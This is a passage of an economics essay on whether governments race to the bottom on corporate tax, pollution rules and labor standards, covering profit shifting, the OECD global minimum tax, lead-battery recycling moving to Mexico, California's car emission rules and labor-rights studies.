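Corporate tax revenue has grown since 2000, although the fall in rates would have cut it by about a quarter if nothing else had changed. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues* shows an average rise from 2.5 percent of GDP in 2000 to 3.5 percent in 2023 across 135 jurisdictions. Corporate tax rose from 12.3 to 17.3 percent of all tax revenue over the same period.

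Revenue as a share of GDP equals the tax rate multiplied by taxable profit as a share of GDP. At a rate of 28 percent, revenue of 2.5 percent of GDP implies taxable profit of about 9 percent of GDP. At 21.2 percent, revenue of 3.5 percent implies about 16.5 percent. The calculation is rough because the two averages cover different countries, but taxable profit must have grown a great deal as a share of GDP.

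Part of the growth came from base broadening, in which governments lower the rate but withdraw deductions and reliefs. Suppose a company earns 100 and can deduct a special allowance of 30. At a rate of 28 percent, it pays 19.6. If the government abolishes the allowance and cuts the rate to 20 percent, the company pays 20. The Tax Foundation says such changes generally made up for the revenue lost to lower rates. However, a manufacturer that had relied on allowances for machinery could end up paying more, while a very profitable company with little equipment gained from the lower rate.

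Profits also grew, and Devereux's *Tax Competition* offers this as one explanation for the steady revenue. He thinks it plausible that open borders contributed to the growth. If so, open borders gave governments more profit to tax while also pushing them to cut their rates.

Incorporation was a third source of corporate tax revenue. A consultant who would pay 40 percent in personal income tax has good reason to form a company if it would pay only 20 percent on the same earnings. Her tax then counts as new corporate tax revenue, although the government collects half as much from her as before. The OECD lists the extent of incorporation among the reasons corporate tax revenue differs between countries, and changes in incorporation can also change revenue within one country.

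Part of the increase in the world average came from poor countries. Low-income jurisdictions raised 0.8 percent of GDP from corporate tax in 2000 and 3.1 percent in 2023, and a simple average counts every country equally.

Rising revenue doesn't rule out a race to the bottom, because governments might have collected still more without competition, though nobody knows how much more. Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, point out that economists have not agreed on the right level of corporate tax, and some models imply that governments should not tax income from capital at all.

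### Whether governments follow one another

Governments sometimes announce that they are competing on corporate tax. Britain's coalition government said in 2010 that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax system in the G20, and it cut the rate from 28 to 20 percent over the next five years. Such statements don't show how common tax competition is or how much of the fall in corporate tax rates it explains.

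Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, looked for a general pattern in 21 OECD countries from 1982 to 1999. They distinguished between two decisions a multinational makes: where to report profit, which depends on the statutory rate, and how much to invest in a country, which depends on the effective marginal tax rate (the tax rate on an investment only just worth making).

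A country's statutory tax rate and its effective marginal rate can differ widely. Suppose a country taxes profit at 30 percent but lets companies deduct the full cost of a machine at once. A company that spends 100 on a machine saves 30 in tax, so it puts in only 70 of its own money. It later keeps 70 percent of what the machine earns. The government has in effect paid 30 percent of the cost and taken 30 percent of the return, which leaves the company's rate of return unchanged. The effective marginal rate is therefore zero, but the company still has a strong incentive to report its profit somewhere with a statutory rate below 30 percent.

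Devereux and colleagues estimated how each government's tax rates responded to the average rates of the others. They found that both kinds of rate responded, but only among countries without capital controls (legal limits on moving money across borders). This difference helps distinguish competition from imitation, because a government can copy its neighbors whether or not capital can leave. In their model, lifting capital controls accounts for almost all of the fall in rates.

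The evidence of tax competition is firmer for statutory rates than for effective marginal rates. Devereux's later review describes the 2008 results as showing that governments responded to other countries' statutory rates but not to their effective marginal rates, the latter as theory predicts for small open economies. On that reading, governments were competing mainly over where companies report their profit.

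The main doubt about the 2008 study is whether Devereux and colleagues mistook a shared trend for governments responding to one another. Each country faced nearly the same average of 20 others, and changes in that average can look like a general change in opinion about tax. They allowed each country its own trend, which only partly solves this problem. Overesch and Rincke (2009) gave more weight to nearby countries, so they could also remove anything that affected all countries in the same year. They still found that governments responded to one another, weakly at first and more strongly over time. According to Devereux and Loretz, Overesch and Rincke's long-run estimate is close to that of the 2008 study.

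Later studies mostly agree. Heimberger, in *Corporate tax competition*, combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found signs of competition, with no consistent evidence that journals had favored positive results. Results for American states are more mixed. Devereux and Loretz cite work by Robert Chirinko and Daniel Wilson that found states moving their taxes in the opposite direction from their rivals. Devereux and Loretz find the clearest evidence of competition in the European Union, where the small countries that joined from 2004 onward added to it. This fits the earlier argument that small countries have the most to gain from undercutting.

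### How a company moves profit without moving its work

Consider a large software group with its headquarters in Country A, which taxes profit at 25 percent. One of its programs brings in $100 million a year from customers in A and costs $20 million in salaries there. The group makes $80 million in profit on the program and owes A $20 million in tax.

The group now sells the copyright to a subsidiary in Country B, where the tax rate is 5 percent and the subsidiary's office may employ two people. The company in A still writes and sells the program, but it pays the subsidiary a royalty of $60 million a year. The royalty counts as a cost, so taxable profit in A falls to $20 million and tax there falls to $5 million. The subsidiary pays $3 million in tax in B. The group's total tax bill drops from $20 million to $8 million, with Country A losing $15 million in revenue and B gaining $3 million.

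Tax authorities try to limit profit shifting by requiring an arm's-length price, the price that two unrelated companies would have agreed on. This works fairly well for steel or wheat, which unrelated companies trade every day, but a unique program has no such market. A corporate group can also sell the copyright to an affiliate early, before it is clear whether the program will succeed, and so pay little tax on the sale.

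A company whose main asset is software can shift profit to a low-tax country more easily than most, because its most valuable property is a legal right that it can transfer by contract without interrupting the business. A car maker can also shift royalties on its patents and brand, but more of its profit comes from plants that tax inspectors can visit. When inspectors challenge a royalty, they often ask where the people who developed and managed the asset work. An AI-run enterprise would have few such people, so a government would find it harder to show that the profit belonged within its borders.

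*The Missing Profits of Nations*, by Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman, gives the best-known estimate of how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens worldwide. It compares how much profit companies report per dollar of wages. In tax havens, foreign-owned companies report far more than local companies do, a gap that does not appear in most other countries. The paper treats the excess as shifted profit and estimates that in 2015 multinationals moved to havens about 36 percent of the profit they earned outside their home countries.

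Critics have questioned both the assumption and the data. A foreign-owned drug factory may earn more per worker than a local bakery because it uses costly equipment and valuable patents, even without any price manipulation. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson argued that some American statistics count the same profit repeatedly as it passes up a chain of subsidiaries, which inflates estimates based on them. Their corrected estimates of lost revenue are much smaller, and their objection matters most for American multinationals.

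Studies of individual companies measure how reported profit changes with tax rates. Heckemeyer and Overesch (2013) combined 25 of them and found a semi-elasticity of about 0.8, meaning that a subsidiary reports roughly 0.8 percent less profit for each percentage point its tax rate rises relative to those of its affiliates. A gap of 20 points, as between A and B, would reduce reported profit by about 16 percent. That is well below the 75 percent that the software group moved, but the studies average over many subsidiaries, including those with nothing easy to shift. Heckemeyer and Overesch also found that internal prices and licensing, the methods in the example, accounted for more of the shifting than loans between subsidiaries.

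The OECD's own data also suggest this, though less precisely. Multinationals' profits are still out of line with where their activity takes place, and the mismatch is much greater in investment hubs, countries that hold very large amounts of foreign investment for their size. The OECD cautions that high inflation in 2023 may have distorted the latest numbers.

Governments do not always want to stop profit shifting. Devereux explains that a country with a high tax rate may keep more real investment if multinationals can avoid part of the tax. Weak rules against avoidance in effect give mobile companies a lower rate, while local shops and builders, which cannot leave, pay the full rate. Devereux regards it as an open question whether any government has done this deliberately.

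### Who pays for the welfare state

Public social spending in the OECD countries takes up a larger share of GDP than it did in 1980, partly because populations have aged. A simple reading of the basic tax-competition model would suggest that welfare states should have shrunk.

Corporate tax provides 11.9 percent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, so losing a quarter of it would cost about 3 percent of the total. African countries are more exposed because they get 21.4 percent of their tax revenue from companies on average, and their total tax revenue is only 16.1 percent of GDP, compared with 33.7 percent in the OECD.

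Openness to trade might even enlarge the state. In *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998), Dani Rodrik compared more than 100 countries and found that those that traded more also had higher government spending relative to GDP. The link was stronger where export and import prices varied more. Rodrik argued that people exposed to shocks from abroad want protection, and governments supply it through public jobs, pensions and benefits.

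Rodrik's finding is only partial evidence against a race to the bottom. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg argued in the same year that country size could produce the pattern, since small countries trade more and spread the fixed costs of government over fewer people. Rodrik also measured trade, and a country can trade heavily while its capital stays in place. For example, a factory that must be near its customers cannot easily leave, however much the country imports.

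Governments can maintain spending while shifting the tax burden to people who are less able to leave. After capital became almost free to move within Europe, taxes on capital changed only slightly in France, Germany and Italy, but taxes on labor rose sharply. In *The Taxing Deed of Globalization* (2019), Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker calculated the income tax and social contributions that employees at different levels of pay owed in each country, then estimated how those amounts changed with the mobility of trade, capital and people. In OECD countries from 1980 to 1994, greater openness went with heavier taxes on high earners. From 1994 to 2007, greater openness reduced the relative burden on the top 1 percent and increased it for the middle class.

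Rodrik's result and that of Egger and colleagues can both be true. Voters in an open economy may demand a larger welfare state, and the government may fund it by taxing middle-income employees, who rarely move abroad for a lower rate. Egger and colleagues did not isolate corporate tax competition from the other effects of globalization, so their study cannot show how much of the shift toward taxing these employees came from that competition. It does suggest that competition reduces workers' take-home pay before it reduces their benefits. Governments can fund benefits this way only while there are enough wages to tax, which automation could change.

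### How the 15 percent minimum works

In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum tax of 15 percent for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15 percent on its profit in one country, that country or another may collect the difference. The agreement does not require any country to raise its statutory rate.

The country where the profit appears has the first claim, through a qualified domestic minimum top-up tax. If it does not collect, the parent company's home country can under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect under the undertaxed profits rule.

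The software group reports $60 million in profit in Country B and pays 5 percent tax there, which is 10 points below the 15 percent minimum. The top-up tax is therefore $6 million.

| | Tax in A ($ million) | Tax in B ($ million) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright stays in A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Copyright in B, no minimum tax | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Copyright in B, B collects the top-up | 5 | 9 | 14 |

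The minimum has halved the gain from shifting profits, but the group still saves $6 million by keeping the copyright in B because A's rate is 25 percent.

Its effect on Country B is larger. Without the agreement, B might lose the subsidiary to a neighbor if it raised its rate. Now the group owes the $6 million whatever B does, and A collects it if B doesn't. B can therefore triple its revenue from the subsidiary without becoming less attractive. By 2025, according to the Tax Foundation, 15 jurisdictions with no corporate tax or a rate below 15 percent had introduced the domestic top-up, including Ireland, Bermuda and the United Arab Emirates.

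Companies with real operations in a low-tax country pay a smaller top-up. The rules exempt an amount of profit equal to a share of the subsidiary's payroll and physical assets. That share shrinks each year until it reaches 5 percent in 2033. Suppose a factory in B also earns $60 million but has a payroll of $100 million and equipment worth $300 million. At 5 percent, the exclusion is $20 million and the top-up falls from $6 million to $4 million. The office that holds the copyright has almost nothing to exclude. An AI-run enterprise would also have little payroll to count, but if it owned its servers, they would count as physical assets.

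The Tax Foundation counted 58 countries with at least one of the three rules in 2025, including 29 with all three. Iceland, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Indonesia were due to add rules by the end of 2026. The Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, which have no corporate tax, had not introduced the domestic top-up tax. Because most countries already charged more than 15 percent, the minimum raises the world average rate by less than half a percentage point. It is meant to stop a small number of countries from offering much lower rates.

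### The exemption for American groups

The United States did not adopt these rules, and it objected to other countries using them to tax American companies. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt corporate groups with a US parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the reason was that American law already taxes these groups' domestic and foreign profits heavily enough. The body of 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiates the minimum tax adopted the exemption on January 5, 2026, as part of a "side-by-side" package.

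The exemption covers financial years beginning in 2026 or later. It takes effect in each country once that country adopts it, and the European Union has confirmed that it applies there, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Other countries can apply for the same treatment, but the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026) reported that only the United States had qualified as of January 5.

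American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes. If the software group had an American parent, it would keep paying $9 million in Country B as long as B kept its top-up tax. If B repealed that tax, the group would pay only $3 million there, and no other country could use the international rules to collect the remaining $6 million. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign income, but it pools income from many countries, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

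B can therefore attract profit from American groups again by taxing it less than its neighbors do. It would need three such subsidiaries at 5 percent to raise as much as it gets from one at 15 percent, which might look feasible to a very small country. But if B repealed the top-up for everyone, other governments would collect the difference from groups based in Europe or Japan, and B would lose that revenue for nothing. The exemption matters for AI in particular because many of the largest developers have American parents.

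The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026) describes domestic top-up taxes as a primary way to protect countries' tax bases, especially those of developing countries. The package also provides for a review of whether the arrangement keeps competition fair. The minimum tax's effect on American groups now depends largely on whether low-tax hosts keep their top-up taxes.

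### From low rates to credits

Governments that can no longer compete through a very low rate can pay companies instead. The minimum tax rules treat some of these payments generously. Suppose a company earns 100 and owes 15 in tax, and its host wants to give it 10. If the host cuts the tax bill to 5, the company's rate is 5 percent, and the top-up tax takes back the whole 10. If the host grants a qualifying refundable credit, which it must pay in cash when the company owes too little tax to use it, the rules count the 10 as income. The company has paid 15 on 110, or 13.6 percent, so the top-up is 1.5 and the company keeps 8.5 of the 10.

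The Tax Foundation reports that countries are considering new credits of this type to keep competing for investment. The 2026 package further protects certain incentives tied to real activity in the host country. The OECD calculates that incentives based on research spending reduced the effective average tax rate on research projects by 34.8 percent on average in 2025. It says competition for highly mobile intangible assets, such as patents and software, may explain some tax incentives, though governments also use incentives to encourage research for its own sake.

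A tax credit for researchers' salaries at least brings researchers to the country, whereas a low tax rate may lead a company to move only its copyrights and registered address there. But the credit costs the government money up front, which gives rich countries an advantage over poor ones that once competed by offering low rates. The 15 percent test counts only taxes on income, so an American state that waives sales tax on a data center's servers does not lower the owner's rate under the rules, however much the waiver is worth.

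## Pollution rules: havens, and standards that rose

A smelter costs far more to move than a charter or a copyright, so governments are likely to compete less over pollution rules than over tax. But where those rules are weak, families who live beside a smelter breathe the pollution.

People who argue about this competition often confuse three claims. The pollution haven effect is a shift of polluting production or investment toward places with weaker environmental rules. It occurs if, for example, the United States tightens a limit on lead and some smelting moves to Mexico as a result, even if most stays. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that as trade becomes freer, dirty industries gather in countries with weak rules, because the rules outweigh wages, raw materials and other reasons for choosing a location. The third claim, a race to the bottom, is about the behavior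 of governments rather than firms.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, firms may move while governments do nothing, or governments may weaken a rule to keep firms that would have stayed anyway.

### Why early studies found so little

Early studies mostly compared industries at a single point in time. They measured how strict the rules were by pollution abatement costs, which are what firms spend to control pollution, as a share of value added (sales minus purchased inputs). If strict rules push production abroad, industries with high abatement costs should face more imports. Most found no such link, and a few found that high-cost industries were leading exporters.

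Some economists concluded that abatement cost too little to matter. The cost averaged 1.22 percent of value added in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1986, though it reached 11.8 percent in the smelting of metals such as copper and lead. Others cited Michael Porter's idea that regulation pushes firms into innovations that save them money. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, instead gave three reasons why the method would hide a real effect.

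Industries differ in ways the data do not record. In those years the United States tended to import clean goods from Mexico and dirty goods from Canada, probably because Mexico had cheap labor for assembly work and Canada had natural resources that are dirty to process. A comparison across industries therefore seems to show that American rules had no effect on trade with Mexico.

Foreign rules are also missing from the data. If Mexico tightens its own rules, some dirty production stays in the United States, which raises average American abatement costs and reduces imports. The pollution haven effect predicts that imports rise with those costs.

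The last problem is that trade changes the measure of strictness. Suppose a metals sector consists of smelters and foundries, each with value added of 50. Smelters spend 20 percent of their value added on abatement and foundries spend 2 percent, so the sector as a whole spends 11 percent. New rules raise these shares to 30 and 3 percent, and most smelting moves abroad, which cuts the smelters' value added to 10. The sector now spends 4.5 out of 60 on abatement, or 7.5 percent. The rules became stricter and imports rose, but a researcher would record a fall in abatement costs as a share of value added.

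Levinson and Taylor dealt with the first problem by comparing each industry with itself over time. For the other two, they predicted each industry's abatement costs from conditions in the states where it was located in 1977, such as income and the pollution that other industries emitted there. Those conditions influence how strictly a state regulates but should not depend on one industry's trade. They estimated that rising abatement costs increased the average industry's yearly net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, about a tenth of the growth in trade with the two countries over the period.

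The size of the effect is uncertain, because the predictors failed one standard test of validity and were rather weak for Mexico. The simpler comparison over time gives smaller effects in the same direction. The same data are evidence against the pollution haven hypothesis, because the country selling dirty goods to the United States was Canada, a rich country with ostensibly strict rules. Strict rules moved some production, but which country made which goods depended mostly on other advantages.

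### Lead batteries and Mexican infants

Later studies found that American air rules shifted factories from one part of the country to another. Evidence that polluting production had moved from rich countries to poor ones remained thin, and the World Bank said in its *World Development Report* for 2020 that this had not happened. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) documented a case of such a move in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

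Recycled batteries supply about 90 percent of the refined lead produced in the United States, and melting down the old lead releases some of it into the air. In January 2009 the US government cut the permitted concentration of lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. By one estimate, meeting the new limit would have cost 14 American plants a combined $9.6 million a year. Companies could instead send used batteries abroad, but the United States had hazardous waste export agreements only with Canada and Mexico.

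Tanaka and colleagues, in the working paper of 2021 that preceded the journal article, followed the change from American air to Mexican births.

| What they measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in US air near plants that emit it | Places above the new limit before 2009, against places already below it | Fell by 0.242 micrograms, from an average of 0.549 |
| US exports of used batteries to Mexico | January 2009 to the end of 2014, after four flat years | Rose fourfold |
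| Value added at Mexican battery recyclers | 2003–2008, then 2008–2013 | Grew 62 percent, then 243 percent (similar industries: 78 percent, then −2 percent) |
| Babies born under 2.5 kg in Mexico | Mothers within two miles of a recycler, against mothers two to four miles away | Rose by 2.0 percentage points, from 9.5 percent |

The harm fell on poor families. In hospitals run by Mexico's Ministry of Health, which mainly serve people outside the social security system, the share of underweight babies rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8 percent, and average birthweight fell by 38.5 grams. These estimates compare mothers who gave birth in the same hospital in the same year, so a change in one hospital's quality cannot explain them. The researchers found no significant change among mothers in private and other public hospitals.

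Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City during those years, so the link between the plants and the births is inferred from timing and distance. The increase appeared in 2009, and there was no upward trend near the plants before then. It is large compared with most estimates of how pollution affects newborns, though lead is unusually toxic and these mothers had limited access to good health care. The researchers found no reliable change in premature births.

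Battery recycling may also be a poor guide to other industries. Pollution control is expensive for recyclers, and both the old batteries and the recovered lead are fairly easy to transport. Industries with high pollution-control costs are usually harder to move, which helps explain why large relocations are rare.

Mexico kept its air standard unchanged and introduced a new rule on recyclers' emissions in January 2015, so it did not take part in a race to the bottom in this case. People near the plants were still worse off, because far more recycling took place under the same air standard. A rule written for a small industry can therefore protect people less once a large one arrives, even if no government loosens it.

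### Whether states follow each other down

Studies of firms cannot show whether governments lower standards to keep them. To find that out, researchers estimate how each American state responds to its rivals, usually with an equation of this form:

E = δ × R + other influences

E is a state's environmental effort in a given year, measured for example by inspections per plant. R is the average effort of the states it competes with, and δ is how strongly it responds to changes in that average. If δ is 0.5, a state raises its effort by half a point when its rivals raise theirs by one point. The other influences include income, unemployment and the party in power.

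A positive δ shows strategic interaction, but a race to the bottom also requires states to follow their rivals down more readily than up. In such a race, a state that inspects 40 percent of its plants each year would cut back if its rivals inspected 30 percent, but would not add inspections if they inspected 50 percent.

Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found nearly the opposite in 2002. States responded to rivals that had started out stricter but not to those that had started out laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet measured strictness by manufacturers' spending on pollution abatement, according to the review in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007). Arik Levinson confirmed in 2003 that states respond to their neighbors, but he found no convincing sign that competition grew stronger in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more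 control.

Abatement spending reflects both the rules a state writes and how strictly it applies them. For much air and water pollution, federal law sets minimum standards and lets states run the programs, so a state cannot legally adopt a weaker standard but can send fewer inspectors. State agencies carried out 96 percent of inspections under the federal Clean Water Act in 2003. In a survey by Konisky, almost half of senior state environmental officials said enforcement was important to companies choosing a site for a new plant.

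Studies of enforcement come closer to finding a race to the bottom. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) examined how strictly states enforced surface mining rules. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their rivals' but not when it was laxer, as a race to the bottom would predict. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined enforcement of air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. It found that states clearly responded to their rivals' enforcement, but they followed it in both directions, becoming stricter as well as laxer.

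Konisky then tested whether the most vulnerable states were in a race that the average result did not show. If mobile capital drives the competition, states with small or slow-growing economies, heavily polluting industries or factories that are cheap to relocate should respond most. Only small size seemed to matter, and the evidence for it was modest. That factories' mobility did not seem to matter counts somewhat against the theory, although he could measure mobility only roughly, from the value of buildings and other structures relative to sales.

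Konisky and Woods later returned to the question together in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, using 35 years of data on mining and air pollution. They report robust evidence of the one-sided pattern in both fields, and for mining the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents. This study deserves more weight than either earlier one because it covers a much longer period, but it does not establish how strictly the states would have enforced the rules without competition, or how much pollution the difference caused.

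Competition has also affected written rules. *The Floor is Now the Ceiling* (2026) notes that many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which bar their environmental agencies from going beyond the federal minimum. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) studied why these laws spread, using differences in when states passed them and how much they covered. The results point to economic competition between states.

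Most of these tests cover one policy at a time and could miss competition across policies. For instance, a state might answer a neighbor's lax pollution rule with a tax cut. In *Chasing the Smokestack*, Fredriksson, List and Millimet found important responses of this kind between 1977 and 1994 and concluded that single-policy tests may understate how much states compete.

Millimet (2013) points out in *Environmental Federalism* that some models of competition produce standards that are too strict, so even a clear finding of competition would not prove that the resulting rules are too lax.

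### How California's car rules spread

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel described competition that raises standards. He contrasted the Delaware effect, in which governments loosen rules to compete for registrations or investment, with what he called the California effect, in which a large market's stricter rules spread because firms must meet them to sell there.

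Los Angeles had severe smog, and California began to regulate car exhaust before the federal government did. When Congress barred states from setting their own exhaust standards in 1967, it allowed California to seek an exemption. Carmakers then had to build a special car for California, build one clean car for the whole country or stop selling in the state.

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year, 120,000 of them in California, and cleaner exhaust equipment adds $200 to the cost of each car. Fitting it to every car costs $200 million. Fitting it only to the California cars costs $274 million: $24 million for the equipment and $250 million for the engineering, testing and stock that a second version needs. It is therefore cheaper to make every car clean. If the company earns $3,000 on each car before these costs, its California sales bring in $360 million, which is enough to justify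 spending $200 million to stay in the state. People in Ohio then get cleaner cars even though Ohio hasn't changed its rules.

Companies that already meet a strict rule have a reason to want it everywhere, because it raises costs for competitors that don't. Vogel describes how German carmakers, already building to American standards, supported stricter limits in Europe, while French and Italian makers of small cars resisted them. Other governments find the rule easier to adopt once the technology exists and large companies have stopped opposing it. In 1977 Congress let other states copy California's standards, and in 1990 it moved national standards toward California's.

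The example shows that the California effect requires a large market. If California bought only 10,000 of the cars, the company would earn $30 million from them and would stop selling there. Making a separate version must also be costly. If a second version added $50 million instead of $250 million, the company would build it and sell the dirtier car elsewhere. Finally, the rule must apply to the product itself, so that a government can enforce it at the point of sale wherever the factory is. The European Union's rules on AI may meet these conditions, since they cover systems sold in Europe.

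California also needed federal permission to enforce its own vehicle pollution rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions from Congress that revoked this permission for the state's newest car and truck rules, and California and other states sued.

### Rules on production, and a charge at the border

Rules on how a company makes something lack this support. A bar of recycled lead looks the same whether or not the recycler filtered its exhaust. The American air standard applied only to plants in the United States, so a company could recycle batteries in Mexico and still sell the lead to American customers. Limits on exhaust from a data center's generators have the same weakness, because customers in other countries can use the computing even if the generators don't meet those countries' limits.

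Buyers sometimes fill part of the gap. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites work by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski on ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for how companies manage their effect on the environment. Companies tend to adopt it when it is common in their country's main export markets. But the standard covers management procedures and sets no limit on emissions.

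Governments can try to apply their production rules to imports, but trade law has often been an obstacle. In 1991 an international trade panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed because the fishing methods killed dolphins. Later rulings gave governments more freedom to apply such rules.

The European Union charges importers for the carbon dioxide emitted in making certain goods, including steel, cement, aluminum and fertilizer. European producers need permits for their emissions, and the border charge is meant to stop them from losing sales to foreign producers that pay nothing for theirs. The charge has applied to imports since January 2026 and will rise to its full level in 2034, as European producers lose their free permits.

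Suppose the full charge is in force, a permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and making a tonne of steel abroad releases two tonnes of it. The importer owes €160 per tonne of steel. If the producer has already paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne at home, the importer deducts €60 and pays €100. The exporting country could raise its own price to €80 and collect the whole €160 itself, without making its steel more expensive in Europe. The global minimum tax gives low-tax countries the same reason to collect a top-up tax before another country does.

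The charge has gaps. A foreign steelmaker can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, and European producers still face cheaper competitors in other markets. Customs officials also need reliable measurements from plants they don't control.

It covers only greenhouse gases, which harm Europe wherever they come from. Lead from a Mexican recycler settles mostly within a few miles of the plant, so the United States has less reason of its own to charge for that pollution. Tanaka and colleagues call instead for rich and poor countries to coordinate environmental policy more, and they expect unequal bargaining power to make that difficult.

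## Labor standards and welfare benefits: factories, ships and cash assistance

Companies can avoid labor rules by moving production abroad, just as American companies avoided an air standard by sending used batteries to Mexico, because a finished product such as a vacuum cleaner does not show how easily the factory could dismiss its staff. In 1993 the American company Hoover moved a vacuum cleaner plant from Dijon, France, to Cambuslang, Scotland. Britain was advertising its flexible rules on hiring and firing at the time, and a Hoover executive said the higher non-wage cost of employing people in France had influenced the decision. The French government called the move "social dumping" and asked the European Commission to investigate.

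### How much investment follows weaker job protection

*A Race to the Bottom?* (Olney 2013) examined whether cases like Hoover's reflected a general pattern in 26 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007. The OECD scores employment protection from zero to six, using items such as severance pay, notice periods and limits on temporary contracts. Britain scored 0.6 in the 1990s and Portugal 4.2 in the late 1980s. Olney compared each country with itself over time and measured investment by the sales of American-owned subsidiaries in that country. When a country's protection score fell by 1 percent, those sales rose by about 0.2 percent in his simplest estimate and by about 0.5 percent in two others designed to rule out reverse causation.

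Investment that could move most easily responded most. A subsidiary that sells to French customers has good reason to stay in France, but one that ships its output back to the United States could be almost anywhere. For sales of the second kind, the simplest estimate was 0.8 percent. The effect was also large in labor-intensive industries, such as machinery and professional services, and absent in industries that employ few people relative to their output, such as utilities and chemicals.

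These effects are modest. The average protection score fell 17 percent over the period, from 2.45 to 2.04. Olney's estimates imply that this decline would have raised subsidiaries' sales by between 3 and 9 percent. Over the same years, American direct investment in OECD countries grew from 4.3 to 14.5 percent of American GDP, so most of the growth must have had other causes.

Earlier studies found that countries with stronger labor standards received more investment. Most compared countries at a single point in time, so they share the weakness of the early pollution studies that Levinson and Taylor criticized. Olney's comparison over time is better evidence of what happens when a government changes a rule.

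### Whether governments cut rights together

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, asked whether governments lower workers' rights when other governments do. They used an index of 37 kinds of violation in 148 countries from 1985 to 2002, including violations of the rights to join a union, bargain collectively and strike. Some items record what the law allows and others what governments and employers actually did, so a country can score well on law and badly on practice. The two scores were only weakly related.

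For each country, the researchers averaged the scores of all the others, giving larger economies more weight. If that average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by 0.41 points. The table shows the response to a fall of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the average typically varies.

| Countries | All labor rights | Practice only | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | −3.8% | −3.0% | No clear effect |
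| Those with weaker rights | −5.1% | −4.3% | No clear effect |
| Those with stronger rights | No clear effect | −0.8% | No clear effect |

In the last two rows, countries respond only to others in the same group. Governments seem to have competed mainly by tolerating violations, much as American states compete over pollution by sending fewer inspectors. Countries that ratified two conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labor standards, had better labor laws but worse labor practices. The published version of the study, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and reaches similar conclusions.

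As with corporate tax, the main difficulty is separating competition from a shared trend, since both law and practice worsened during the period. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing each country with the average for that year, but the method fails here because the country with the highest score necessarily has the lowest-scoring rivals. If three countries score 30, 20 and 10, the average of the other two is 15 for the first country, 20 for the second and 25 for the third. The comparison therefore shows a negative relationship between a country's score and its rivals' average even if governments ignore one another.

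Davies and Vadlamannati found such a reversal when they tried this method, and so did Olney. Both studies therefore relied on weaker controls for the trend. Davies and Vadlamannati point out that rights fell at a similar pace in countries with strong and weak protection, yet only those with weak protection responded strongly to their peers. A shared trend alone would not easily produce that difference.

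Olney's estimates of how governments respond to one another are harder to accept. When rivals' average job protection fell by 1 percent, a country's own fell by 1.1 to 1.8 percent in his simplest estimates and by as much as 2.9 percent in others. If every government more than matched its rivals' cuts, each round of cuts would be larger than the last and protection would collapse. But average protection fell by 17 percent over 22 years, and France and New Zealand had stricter rules at the end of the period than at the start. Olney tried to isolate changes caused by domestic politics and union membership, but his figures probably still include some of the common trend toward flexible labor markets.

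Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, raised a different objection, that earlier studies of labor rights had counted responses to rivals' improvements as well as to their cuts. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked only at years in which competitors' treatment of unions had worsened. They also identified competitors more carefully, based on whether two countries exported similar products and in what quantities, so that an exporter of plywood did not count as a rival to an exporter of steel.

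They found no race in 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 or in 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Nor did they find that governments delayed improvements until their competitors had made them. This is strong evidence against a race driven by exports. They did not test for one driven by investment, but their objection about direction also applies to the earlier investment studies. The evidence that governments respond to one another is therefore weaker for labor rights than for statutory tax rates, where researchers could compare countries with and without capital controls.

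### Which rights give way

Investment and trade may affect workers differently. Mosley and Uno (2007), in *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, studied collective labor rights in 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that received more foreign direct investment tended to have better labor rights, while trade competition was associated with worse ones. One possible reason is that multinationals with well-known brands want to avoid scandals at factories they own, while unknown suppliers compete mainly on price.

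The kind of right also matters, because a law on overtime pay costs an employer money from the first week, while a law that allows strikes costs nothing until workers strike. If 1,000 workers each do ten hours of overtime a week at a basic wage of $2 an hour, a 50 percent premium costs the factory $10,000 a week. A government that wants both a good reputation and more investment might therefore grant the right to strike without requiring an overtime premium.

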